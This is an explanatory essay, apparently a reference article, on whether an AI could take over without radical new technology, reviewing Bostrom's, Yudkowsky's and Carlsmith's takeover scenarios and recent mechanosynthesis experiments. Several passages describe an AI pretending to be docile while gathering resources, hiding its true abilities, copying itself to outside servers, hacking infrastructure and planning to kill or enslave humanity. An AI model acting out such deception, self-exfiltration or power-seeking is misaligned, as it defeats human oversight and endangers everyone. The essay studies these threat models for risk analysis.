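# Technological pessimism in AI risk debates: could AI take over without radical new science?

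## What does technological pessimism mean in debates about AI risk?

Many AI researchers worry that AI systems could one day take control of the world from humans. In the best-known accounts, the AI wins by using something nobody has yet invented, often microscopic machines that copy themselves. In this debate, technological pessimism is the assumption that an AI system will have no such radical new discovery to use, perhaps because none is physically possible or because developing one would take too long to matter. The assumption limits the technology available to the AI but not how intelligent the AI is.

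Outside this debate, technological pessimism usually means a moral outlook. Prindle Institute's *Kill-Switch Tractors and Techno-Pessimism* describes it as the expectation that technological advances will make society and human life worse. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, analyses the opposite view, that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Both views concern whether technology is good for people, whereas the assumption in the AI debate concerns how much powerful technology remains within reach, so someone can hold it and still like technology. People can also fear AI without sharing the moral outlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, yet on the book's website, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, they call themselves much more optimistic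 than the average person about nuclear power, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

Economists use the term in a sense that comes closer. In *Is Technological Progress a Thing of the Past?* (2015), the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes the "techno-pessimism" of Robert Gordon and others as the claim that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit, such as running water, electricity and antibiotics, so future inventions will change life far less. A famous slogan for this view, "everything that can be invented has been invented", is usually but wrongly attributed to Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office in the 1890s. Conversable Economist's *Technological pessimism and too good to check quotations* (2012) points out that Duell told Congress in 1899 that America's economic future depended on innovation. Mokyr replies to Gordon that science "builds taller and taller ladders",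 because better instruments lead to discoveries, which lead to better instruments. For example, Robert Boyle's air pump of the 1650s prepared the way for steam engines.

That dispute is about economic growth, which is a poor guide to whether any particular invention is available, since a stagnant economy could still produce a ruinous weapon. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that even a hundredfold rise in world GDP would not show whether AI systems could build molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

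### Which outcome, and which AI?

AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. Humanity would then suffer disempowerment, the loss of its ability to decide its own future. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are powerless relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Extinction, the death of every human, is much harder to bring about and isn't necessary for a takeover, since an AI could command every government and army with eight billion people still alive.

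Writers do not always distinguish AI control of humanity from human extinction. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems have killed, enslaved or forcibly contained humanity. Grouping these outcomes does not harm his argument that the danger is serious, but the distinction matters when asking which tools the AI would need. Control requires leverage over the people who run things, while extinction requires reaching everyone, including those in bunkers and on remote islands.

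Debates about AI risk also consider AI at different levels of ability. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice, but they add that it remains a theoretical possibility for now. Human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person working at a computer can do. Karnofsky's essay uses almost exactly this standard, an AI with no body that can do anything a human could do while working remotely. Any threat from such systems would come more from their numbers and coordination than from how intelligent each one is.

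### Three versions of the premise

Versions of technological pessimism differ in how much technology they rule out for the AI. On the existing-technology version, the AI can use only what people have already built. The ordinary-engineering version lets known technologies get better and cheaper but rules out radical discoveries, meaning new results or inventions that give their owner powers no existing technology provides. The slow-development version, the weakest, accepts that radical technology is possible but holds that developing it takes years or decades of experiment and construction. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a version of this last view. It holds that even if self-replicating nanobots are physically possible, developing them takes focused physical research that today needs leading human-run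 laboratories.

The strictest version of technological pessimism has to assume that all technology except the AI itself stays at its present level. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so freezing AI as well would rule out the system whose powers are being debated.

Four examples show where the versions part company.

| Example | Existing-technology version | Ordinary-engineering version | Slow-development version |
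|---|---|---|---|
| A present-day drone | Available | Available | Available |
| A better factory robot | Ruled out | Available | Available |
| An organism that known biology suggests could be built | Ruled out | Disputed | Available, perhaps after a delay |
| A self-replicating nanomachine | Ruled out | Ruled out | Available only after years or decades |

Engineered organisms are harder to classify than drones or nanomachines. Biologists already alter viruses and bacteria, so a new microbe can look like a product of familiar methods. But a living cell also copies itself and assembles molecules, which is more or less what nanotechnologists hope to build machines to do. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, another LessWrong essay, classes organisms that an AI could program to carry out tasks as "a variation of nanotechnology". A commenter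 at Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who follow AI risk, goes further. Asked whether any set of "nanotech things" could cause human extinction, the commenter says yes and gives pandemics as the reason.

If viruses count as nanotechnology, then nanotechnology is older than humanity and the label cannot distinguish radical technologies from ordinary ones. The LessWrong essay classifies programmable organisms as nanotechnology, yet in its scenario where nanotechnology does not work, the AI still has genetically modified bird flu and smallpox. Classifying technologies by what they let their users do works somewhat better. A modified flu that spreads and kills much as known strains do would count as ordinary, while an organism that builds computers on instruction would count as radical. A pathogen made by known methods but far worse than any natural one would still be hard to classify.

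Robots also make it hard to separate ordinary engineering from radical new technology. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI might transform manufacturing, describes three stages: human labourers directed by AI, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology. These correspond roughly to existing technology, ordinary engineering and radical discovery. The essay estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, provided that AI did all the mental work. Each robot in such a factory might be only a better version of one already on sale. Yet an industry that doubled every year without human workers would give its owner a power that nobody has today, and a sceptic could fairly object that this is too radical a change to call ordinary engineering.

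### Where the premise enters the takeover argument

The case for expecting an AI takeover has four steps:

1. Somebody builds a capable AI.
2. The AI has the wrong aims.
3. It can win control from humanity.
4. It can keep what it wins.

Carlsmith's report contains a fuller version with six premises, which Thorstad (2026) labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first three are that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals (Possibility), that they will have strong reasons to do so (Incentives), and that systems with acceptable aims will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy (Alignment Difficulty). The other three are that some of the flawed systems will seek power over humans (Power-Seeking), that this will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less everyone (Disempowerment), and that such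 an outcome would destroy humanity's long-term potential (Catastrophe). Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps the six onto a shorter chain of capability, misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe.

In both versions, the word "permanent" combines taking control and keeping it into one premise, though they require different tools. To take control, an AI needs weapons, money, allies or a very good deception. To keep control without human help, it needs to be self-sufficient, including having power stations, chip factories and machines that keep working without human repair. Self-replicating nanomachines would provide the means for both, which is why the debate depends so much on whether they are available.

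Thorstad attacks the argument over the AI's aims, which the premise barely addresses. He says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful to an AI therefore falls well short of showing that the AI would disempower humanity to get it. If Thorstad is right, the argument fails at the second step no matter how many superweapons remain to be discovered. The premise is still indirectly relevant to whether an AI would seek power because, as Carlsmith notes, a strategically sophisticated AI is less likely to make bids for power that will probably fail. An AI with poor tools might therefore bide its time or settle for cooperation, whatever its aims.

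Carlsmith treats getting and keeping power as a serious hurdle for an AI that seeks it, and he lists eleven mechanisms that could affect whether it succeeds. These include technology development, secrecy, hacking, money, human labour, social influence and coordination between copies of the same system. Technological pessimism rules out most technology development and narrows a few of the other mechanisms. For instance, "destructive capacity" would no longer include new types of weaponry, but it would still include nuclear weapons and drones. Carlsmith offers the list as a set of illustrations, partly to show how constrained even a very capable AI might be, so the number of mechanisms is not evidence that any of them would lead to takeover.

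### A ceiling on technology is not a ceiling on intelligence

People who doubt that nanomachines can be built often doubt superintelligence too, and the two doubts are easy to confuse. A limit on intelligence would prevent any AI from thinking much better than the best humans, while a limit on technology would mean that certain devices could not be built, however intelligent the designer.

Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that human thought is near any hard limit. A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, which fire at most hundreds of times a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Computer chips cycle about two billion times a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures show that there is room to improve on the human brain, but not how much better a machine would become at science or strategy, or what chemistry permits. One commenter on *For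 FAI*, a discussion of whether AI safety advocates should rely on nanotechnology to make their case, designs novel arrangements of atoms for a living and finds it hard to believe that people lack a general-purpose nanoassembler only because they are "not smart enough".

The European conquest of North America is an example of a technological advantage without greater intelligence. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI points out in a comment that the Europeans were no cleverer than the people they met. They brought cannons, muskets and diseases, and without their tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

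Epoch AI finds the same gap in present-day forecasts. The prediction that AI will produce starships and nanotechnology within a few years rests on two claims. The first is that AI systems will improve very fast once they automate AI research, and the second is that enough brilliant AI workers could then build such things quickly. Epoch AI considers the first quite plausible but complains that almost nobody has studied the second. Some inventions, such as nuclear weapons, are harder to develop than others, such as axes, so how long an invention takes depends on the invention as well as the inventor.

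Authors who seem to disagree about takeover are therefore sometimes describing different scenarios. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares limit neither the AI's intelligence nor its technology, and expect a superintelligence to push its technology close to the limits of physical possibility. Karnofsky limits only intelligence. His human-level AI systems still research advanced weapons, including biological ones, so his argument does not show that takeover is possible with existing technology. The LessWrong essay on robotic infrastructure limits both, in what it calls a "no-miracle scenario" with neither superintelligence nor nanobots. The remaining case, a superintelligence confined to ordinary tools, is perhaps the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how far better planning can make up for worse equipment.

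### Dismissing takeover, or testing it

Sceptics use technological pessimism to dismiss AI risk altogether. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the state of nanotechnology research, reports that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, cites "diamondoid bacteria" as grounds for rejecting AI risk and calls the idea "patently ridiculous". The term refers to hypothetical germ-sized machines made of diamond-like material. The argument is that takeover requires a radical discovery and that no such discovery will arrive in time, so takeover will not happen. Ridiculing nanobots supports only the second claim, and the first needs its own defence.

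Rendall and colleagues report a different sceptical view from the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents from AI-enabled attacks, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and they insist that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their reply is weaker against someone who assumes technological pessimism, because unknown inventions are a large part of what makes a superintelligence hard to imagine. Without such inventions, the AI has to work with drones, money, persuasion and other things that people already understand, even if it might combine them in ways nobody expects.

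Proponents grant the premise for the sake of argument, usually without believing it. The LessWrong essay explains that many people think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the two together even less likely, so it makes sense to look for a catastrophe that requires neither. If the case for takeover holds up under the premise, doubts about nanomachines are not enough to dismiss it. Otherwise, the danger is no greater than the chance that the premise is false. In the essay's alternative scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country, fills it with robots and then attacks everyone else. But without nanotechnology, the AI needs a robot economy comparable in size to the whole world's, and the essay concedes that hiding it "could be difficult".

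## What does new technology do in the classic takeover scenarios?

A robot economy as large as the world's would be hard to hide. The best-known takeover scenarios avoid this problem by having the AI build something far smaller. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one such scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky told another for many years. In both, the AI's inventions copy themselves, so a microscopic first batch could multiply to cover the planet.

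### Bostrom's superpowers

*Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" of his AI. The AI can improve its own intelligence, plan strategically, manipulate people, hack computers, research technology and make money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, so two rivals can't have the same one at once.

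Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. Second, it becomes better than the researchers at improving itself, and its intelligence increases rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be docile while it collects money, computers and human helpers. Fourth, once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom suggests it might begin by killing everyone with a weapon it developed and spread around the world during the secret phase.

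Bostrom does not treat the new weapon as essential. An AI might instead hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or hack into existing weapons. He thinks these routes may be needlessly slow, since they depend on human minds and bodies rather than on machinery that works at molecular speed. On this account, if technological pessimism is right, the AI would be slower but would still have ways to win. The delay could reduce its chances, because Bostrom expects a single AI to dominate only if it gets far ahead before rivals catch up.

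Bostrom opens his chapter by arguing from analogy that humans dominate the Earth because slightly better brains let them accumulate knowledge and technology, so a much better mind could become extremely powerful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a far larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. By this reasoning, an AI might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. One member of the reading group adds that human intelligence hardly accounts for the huge rise in human abilities over the past 20,000 years, and credits culture and accumulated skills instead.

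If Davis and the reader are right, the human example mainly supports worry about an AI that can invent things, and gives less reason to worry about one with the same tools as its opponents. However, an AI would start with most of what people have ever written down, while early humans had to work out that knowledge over thousands of years.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Yudkowsky's older story, which Katja Grace's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) reproduces, has five steps. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. It then pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the contents of the vials they send. The proteins form a crude machine that can follow instructions, and this machine builds better ones until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom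 retells the story and points out that only the first and last steps require superhuman skill at technology, while finding a gullible stranger on the internet takes no more than human intelligence.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, adds a weapon called "diamondoid bacteria" to the end of the scenario. The AI's tiny factories build these bacteria, which run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

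Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do, meaning that it could do at least this much. If a novice can see how to win a chess position, a grandmaster can win it too, probably with a better move. Likewise, if a human can describe a winning plan, a superintelligence should be able to find that plan or a better one. Critics therefore can't refute Yudkowsky just by showing that an AI would be unlikely to choose diamondoid bacteria. Bostrom takes a similar view of his own scenario and warns readers against fixating on its details.

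But the claim commits him to two things. First, the machines must be physically possible, because a plan that cannot work sets no lower bound. Yudkowsky says "pretty detailed analysis" supports this, but *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* criticizes the scenario at length. Second, the AI must be able to build the machines starting from little more than an internet connection, and without years of failed experiments. *AGI Ruin* comes close to stating this outright. Yudkowsky writes that training an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI that succeeds must apply what it learned from quite different problems.

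If either commitment fails, Yudkowsky can still reply that a superintelligence would find some other way to win. That may be true, but nanotechnology was his main evidence for it, so he would need a new example. It would be harder for him to defend his prediction that defeat would be at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth "falls over dead within the same second", because no existing weapon comes close to that.

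Nanotechnology also appears in Yudkowsky's account of how humans might save themselves. He argues that whoever first controls a powerful and safe AI must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is to have nanomachines destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. If nanomachines are unavailable, the rescuers can't use them either, yet some of the dangers on his list would remain, including an AI that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or one that can manipulate people as if they were machinery.

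Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in the Guardian article *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. That failed prediction is a reason to distrust his sense of timing, though Shariatmadari allows that a serial doom-monger can still be right. It has little bearing on whether the nanotechnology is possible.

### What the AI loses without nanotechnology

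The LessWrong essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* identifies five functions of nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenario. It would hide the AI's preparations, let the AI kill everyone at once, free it from relying on human labour, supply new equipment quickly and provide better computers. Losing some of these would set the AI back much more than losing others, and the size of each setback depends on whether its goal is human extinction or only control.

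Without radical new technology, the first thing an AI loses is concealment. Nobody would notice microscopic machines until they struck, but people can see factories and robot armies, and according to the essay they would attack before the AI had finished building. An AI with ordinary tools would have to hide its intentions instead. That might be easier than it sounds, since companies want robots and data centres anyway. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that human allies could own the AI's property on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. But the AI would have to keep up the disguise until it finished building, and one leak or failed test could expose it.

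Without a simultaneous attack, the AI would have to fight people who know they are under attack. According to the essay, survivors could do great damage by wrecking the power grid, because AI systems need a constant supply of electricity and people do not. This matters most to an AI that aims for human extinction, since an AI could take control without fighting everyone.

Dependence on human workers would change the AI's plans more than anything else. If it killed the people who run the power stations and repair the computers, it would soon stop working. The essay concedes that an AI without robots could kill everybody only by destroying itself as well, but adds that it could still rule by enslaving people. So unless ordinary robots are good enough to replace human labour, an AI has a strong practical reason to keep humans alive, even if it cares nothing for them.

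Construction would also take longer. The essay gives a few weeks for laboratories to make the DNA and a few days for the first nanobots to multiply. Its guess for robots building more robots is around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It includes no calculation for any of these figures. A year looks short for an industry that must grow to the size of the world economy. At the yearly doubling estimated in *The industrial explosion*, an industry that started at 1% of the world economy would take nearly seven years to match it. Other AI systems could use the delay to take over other countries, and the essay says the world might end up with several AI powers instead of one.

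The last function is better computing. Without it, the AI would depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or switch off, and rival systems might soon become just as intelligent. A commenter on *Total Nano Domination*, a LessWrong post, imagines self-copying microrobots that each have the computing power of a 2020 chip half their size. Anyone who owned them could build vast supercomputers very cheaply. But the same commenter notes that if intelligence has any upper limit, an AI with a 30-minute head start would reach it only 30 minutes earlier. Such computing would also only extend a lead the AI already had, because the post assumes that the AI is mildly superintelligent when it designs the first nanobots.

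Nanotechnology is so useful in these scenarios because it does all five jobs, while most substitutes do only one or two. A plague can kill people but can't run a power station. Robots can do that work, but they are hard to hide. Apart from programmable organisms, the essay finds only one near-equivalent, which is a world where every household already owns a robot, so people would have installed the AI's equipment themselves.

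### Multiplying two unlikely things

Critics objected early on that the scenario requires both superintelligence and nanotechnology. Someone who gives each a 20% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the pair only 4%. One commenter had already written a post called "Questions regarding the nanotechnology-AI-risk conjunction" when Grace published her request.

Superintelligence and nanotechnology are probably related, though, because a superintelligence would be better than people at finding a route to nanotechnology, if one exists. The chance of both is the chance of superintelligence multiplied by the chance of nanotechnology given superintelligence. If the first figure is 20% and the second is 60% instead of 20%, the chance of both is 12%. Someone who thinks physics forbids such machines will not raise the second figure at all.

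The objection also covers only one route to takeover. It seriously weakens the claim that an AI needs nanotechnology. The LessWrong essay makes that claim when it calls nanotechnology seemingly "the only option" for killing everybody, though it then describes an alternative. The objection weakens Bostrom's argument much less, because he allows for takeover through politics, finance and existing weapons. The probability of takeover by those routes has to be added to the total, and multiplying the first two numbers doesn't help estimate it.

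Grace wrote *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, to find such routes. She asked what an AI might do without a solution to protein folding and a DNA laboratory to write to. She wanted ways to get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, with only limited use of advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers. The technology had to be what "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years", a period that ends in 2029. These rules are close to the ordinary-engineering version of technological pessimism.

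Readers replied with hacking, blackmail, highly successful companies and advice so good that everyone follows it. In the most detailed hacking proposal, the AI starts with a published security flaw and searches each computer it enters for passwords and keys. Eventually it can send malicious software updates to nearly every machine, and it uses them to operate factory robots. Another commenter countered with Stuxnet, malware that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its controllers could break the centrifuges but could not use Iran's nuclear programme to build bombs and rockets. Hackers have become far more capable since 2014, but takeover by hacking alone still faces the problem that damaging equipment is easier than making useful things with it.

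Some readers objected to the whole exercise. One called it a request for scary stories and wanted at least a couple of pages on the assumed level of technology before any analysis. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The parody illustrates that a scenario can credit an AI with powers that ordinary progress would soon give to everybody. Technological pessimism partly answers this complaint because it fixes the technology in advance, so the AI has to win by using it better than people do.

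### The 2025 scenario

Yudkowsky's own example has since changed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares imagine a near-future company, Galvanic, that has just trained an advanced reasoning model called Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide of the same name. Sable conceals its real abilities and copies itself to outside servers. It cannot yet redesign itself safely while preserving its goals, according to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, so it instead gains power through scams, remote work, bribery, lobbying and criminal networks. It also encourages the development of robots and automated laboratories, and sabotages rival AI projects. It then uses a specialised biomedical model to design a contagious virus, which escapes from a laboratory after human mistakes and some manipulation. The illness seems mild at first but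 later causes many kinds of cancer.

The human economy gives Sable most of what nanotechnology would have supplied. The virus looks like the result of a laboratory accident, which hides Sable's role. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions that the pandemic comes in several waves rather than as a simultaneous attack. People keep working on Sable's behalf. The survivors need AI-designed gene therapies, so they build still more computing power for it, as I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* explains. At least one reader who had followed nanotechnology research since the 1990s welcomed the book's move away from exotic nanomachines as the main threat.

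The story still depends on Sable's virus, which is unlike any that people have made, so it violates the existing-technology version of the premise and is a borderline case for the ordinary-engineering version. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, also notes that Sable has abilities that the most powerful models of the time lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. These abilities are compatible with technological pessimism, which limits only the AI's tools.

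The book's website makes clear that Yudkowsky and Soares have not given up on radical technology either. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* stresses that they offer the Sable story only as an example. The story shows that they can describe a path to AI victory without nanomachines, but it is weak evidence that the path would work, because every fraud, act of sabotage and laboratory leak in it works out in the AI's favor.

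Other forecasters still expect nanotechnology to arrive early. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, one of those whose predictions Epoch AI questions, thinks that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies of this kind within "a year or two". Since the agents come before the inventions in this forecast, they might already have taken control, if they wanted it, before the first nanomachine was ready.

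## Is self-replicating nanotechnology physically achievable?

Cotra's forecast assumes that molecular nanotechnology is possible. Scientists have argued about that since the 1980s, and for most of that time they had calculations but very few experiments. If the technology is impossible, or takes decades to develop, the AI in the classic takeover scenarios loses its main tool.

### Drexler's proposal

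The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of self-replicating nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, he predicted that within 30 years there would be "molecular assemblers", devices that guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. He set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis.

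Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, called mechanosynthesis, a machine would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot, so that it met only the molecule it was supposed to react with. The machine's parts need to be stiff, because molecules shake constantly at room temperature and a floppy arm would miss its target, so Drexler's followers favour diamond and similar materials. One commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* points out that without stiff parts, the machinery would end up much like biology, where each step succeeds only some of the time and cells need systems for repair and recycling.

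The machines would be fast because they are small. A part that moves at speed *v* over a distance *L* completes *v/L* movements per second, so a part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many. A kilogram of tiny machines handles about as much material per movement as a kilogram of large ones, so output per kilogram also rises a millionfold.

According to a review from about 2015 by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* estimates that each device would perform over a million operations per second and that a factory could double its own equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, one kilogram of factory would become a tonne in about 28 hours, given enough energy and raw material. The bacterium *E. coli* copies itself even faster, about every 20 minutes in a rich broth. The factory would differ from bacteria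 in its products, which could include computers and weapons.

Drexler's mature design is a desktop factory with conveyors, computers and positioning devices of various sizes, and it contains no roaming nanobots. He told Open Philanthropy that his analysis of small mobile assemblers was less certain than his analysis of factories. Takeover stories usually need machines that can operate and multiply outdoors, so they rely on the version he has studied less. Drexler thinks runaway replicators, often called "grey goo", are possible in principle, but only if somebody designs them on purpose.

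### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said that to control a reaction atom by atom, a machine would need many tiny "fingers" around one spot. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

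Drexler and Smalley then argued in a series of letters, which Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his machines had no fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without gripping every atom, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley agreed about enzymes but thought they left Drexler with a dilemma. Enzymes work in water, and water-based life cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. A wet nanobot could therefore build little beyond what living things already build, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

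Drexler chose chemistry without water, arguing that exact positioning would do much of what water and enzymes do, by keeping unwanted molecules apart and lining up the right ones for repeated collisions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer could change the conditions or aim for a different product. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

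Drexler was right that his proposals never included the fingers Smalley criticized. Smalley's last objection was harder to answer, because only experiments could show how long the list of workable reactions was. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) took up the question in a review of US nanotechnology research. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such a factory. It recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though its report spent only two pages on related ideas.

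Open Philanthropy also interviewed five specialists, who generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. Two of them, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, advocated the technology. None suggested that Drexler's debate with Smalley had settled the matter.

### The attempt to build with diamond

Some of Drexler's supporters had already started work on an assembler. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist known as titotal investigated the project's history. The group planned four stages: placing atoms on diamond, building complex structures, running many tools in parallel, and making a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

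Almost all of the group's published work was theory or simulation. One study simulated attempts to use a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small cannot grip the atoms by friction, so it has to bond chemically with them and then break that bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick.

In the simulation, the carbon bonded easily to the diamond but tended to come off when the tool withdrew. The better of two tools failed four times out of five. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe. The tools could also fuse with or ruin each other on contact, a serious problem for a factory that needs huge numbers of them to work side by side.

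Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had written a detailed critique of the idea in 2004. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond produced only a few blurry images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and when the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. They then turned to silicon, which is much easier to clean, and operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force.

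titotal found barely any mention of the field after 2013 and judged it "fairly dead". At the 2023 pace of research, titotal guessed, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was very far off, because nobody had yet used such microscopes to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

This history is stronger evidence against diamond nanofactories than against nanofactories in general. One team tried for ten months, and the wider project was short of money. titotal accepts that other materials might work better, but expects new difficulties at each later stage, including how a self-copying factory would collect carbon, power itself and move around.

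### Carbon on silicon, 2025–2026

The work had continued in private. A scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* mentions a firm called Nanofactory Corporation, active by 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its recent papers.

The company's researchers use a new form of scanning tunnelling microscope. A standard one images a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. Scientists often don't know exactly how the tip's atoms are arranged, which makes it a poor chemical tool. The new method replaces the tip with molecules of known structure, which can both image a flat silicon chip and react with it. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues used such molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically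 Precise Fabrication* (2025). They succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on the experiments.

The next step was to add atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites, then added more carbon to pairs they had already placed, making chains of four atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the original tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They redesigned the tool so that it only removes silicon.

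| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

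These results make part of titotal's account out of date, since it said that depositing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. They also answer Smalley's sticky fingers objection, at least for these reactions, because the tool usually releases its carbon in the right place. *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems in these systems. It appeared in a publication for supporters of cryonics, who hope that molecular machines will revive frozen patients, but its conclusion on this narrow point seems right. But Smalley's "very short list" is still short. The three papers cover removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon in pairs, and *Frontiers of Longevity Science* mentions that the company has also removed carbon.

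The success rates are impressive for chemistry but low for manufacturing. If each step works with probability *p*, a structure that takes *n* steps is built correctly with probability *pⁿ*. The four carbon steps in the table would all succeed about 70% of the time, and a hundred steps at 97% each would all succeed about 5% of the time. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Drexler predicted that well-chosen reactions would be as reliable as the switches in a computer, a far higher standard. Inspection helps because researchers can sometimes correct the errors they find. Blue and colleagues found a stray silicon atom after one operation and removed it with another.

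Nothing in these experiments copies itself. The researchers work in an extreme vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, or 77 degrees above it for some of the silicon removal. They perform one operation at a time and need a fresh molecule for each transfer. Their largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms. All the researchers have worked for a company that wants to sell the technology, and the underlying data are private. The company published its first paper on removing atoms at least 17 years after it started. That pace fits the slow-development version of technological pessimism better than the view that such machines are impossible.

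### Could a machine outdo a bacterium?

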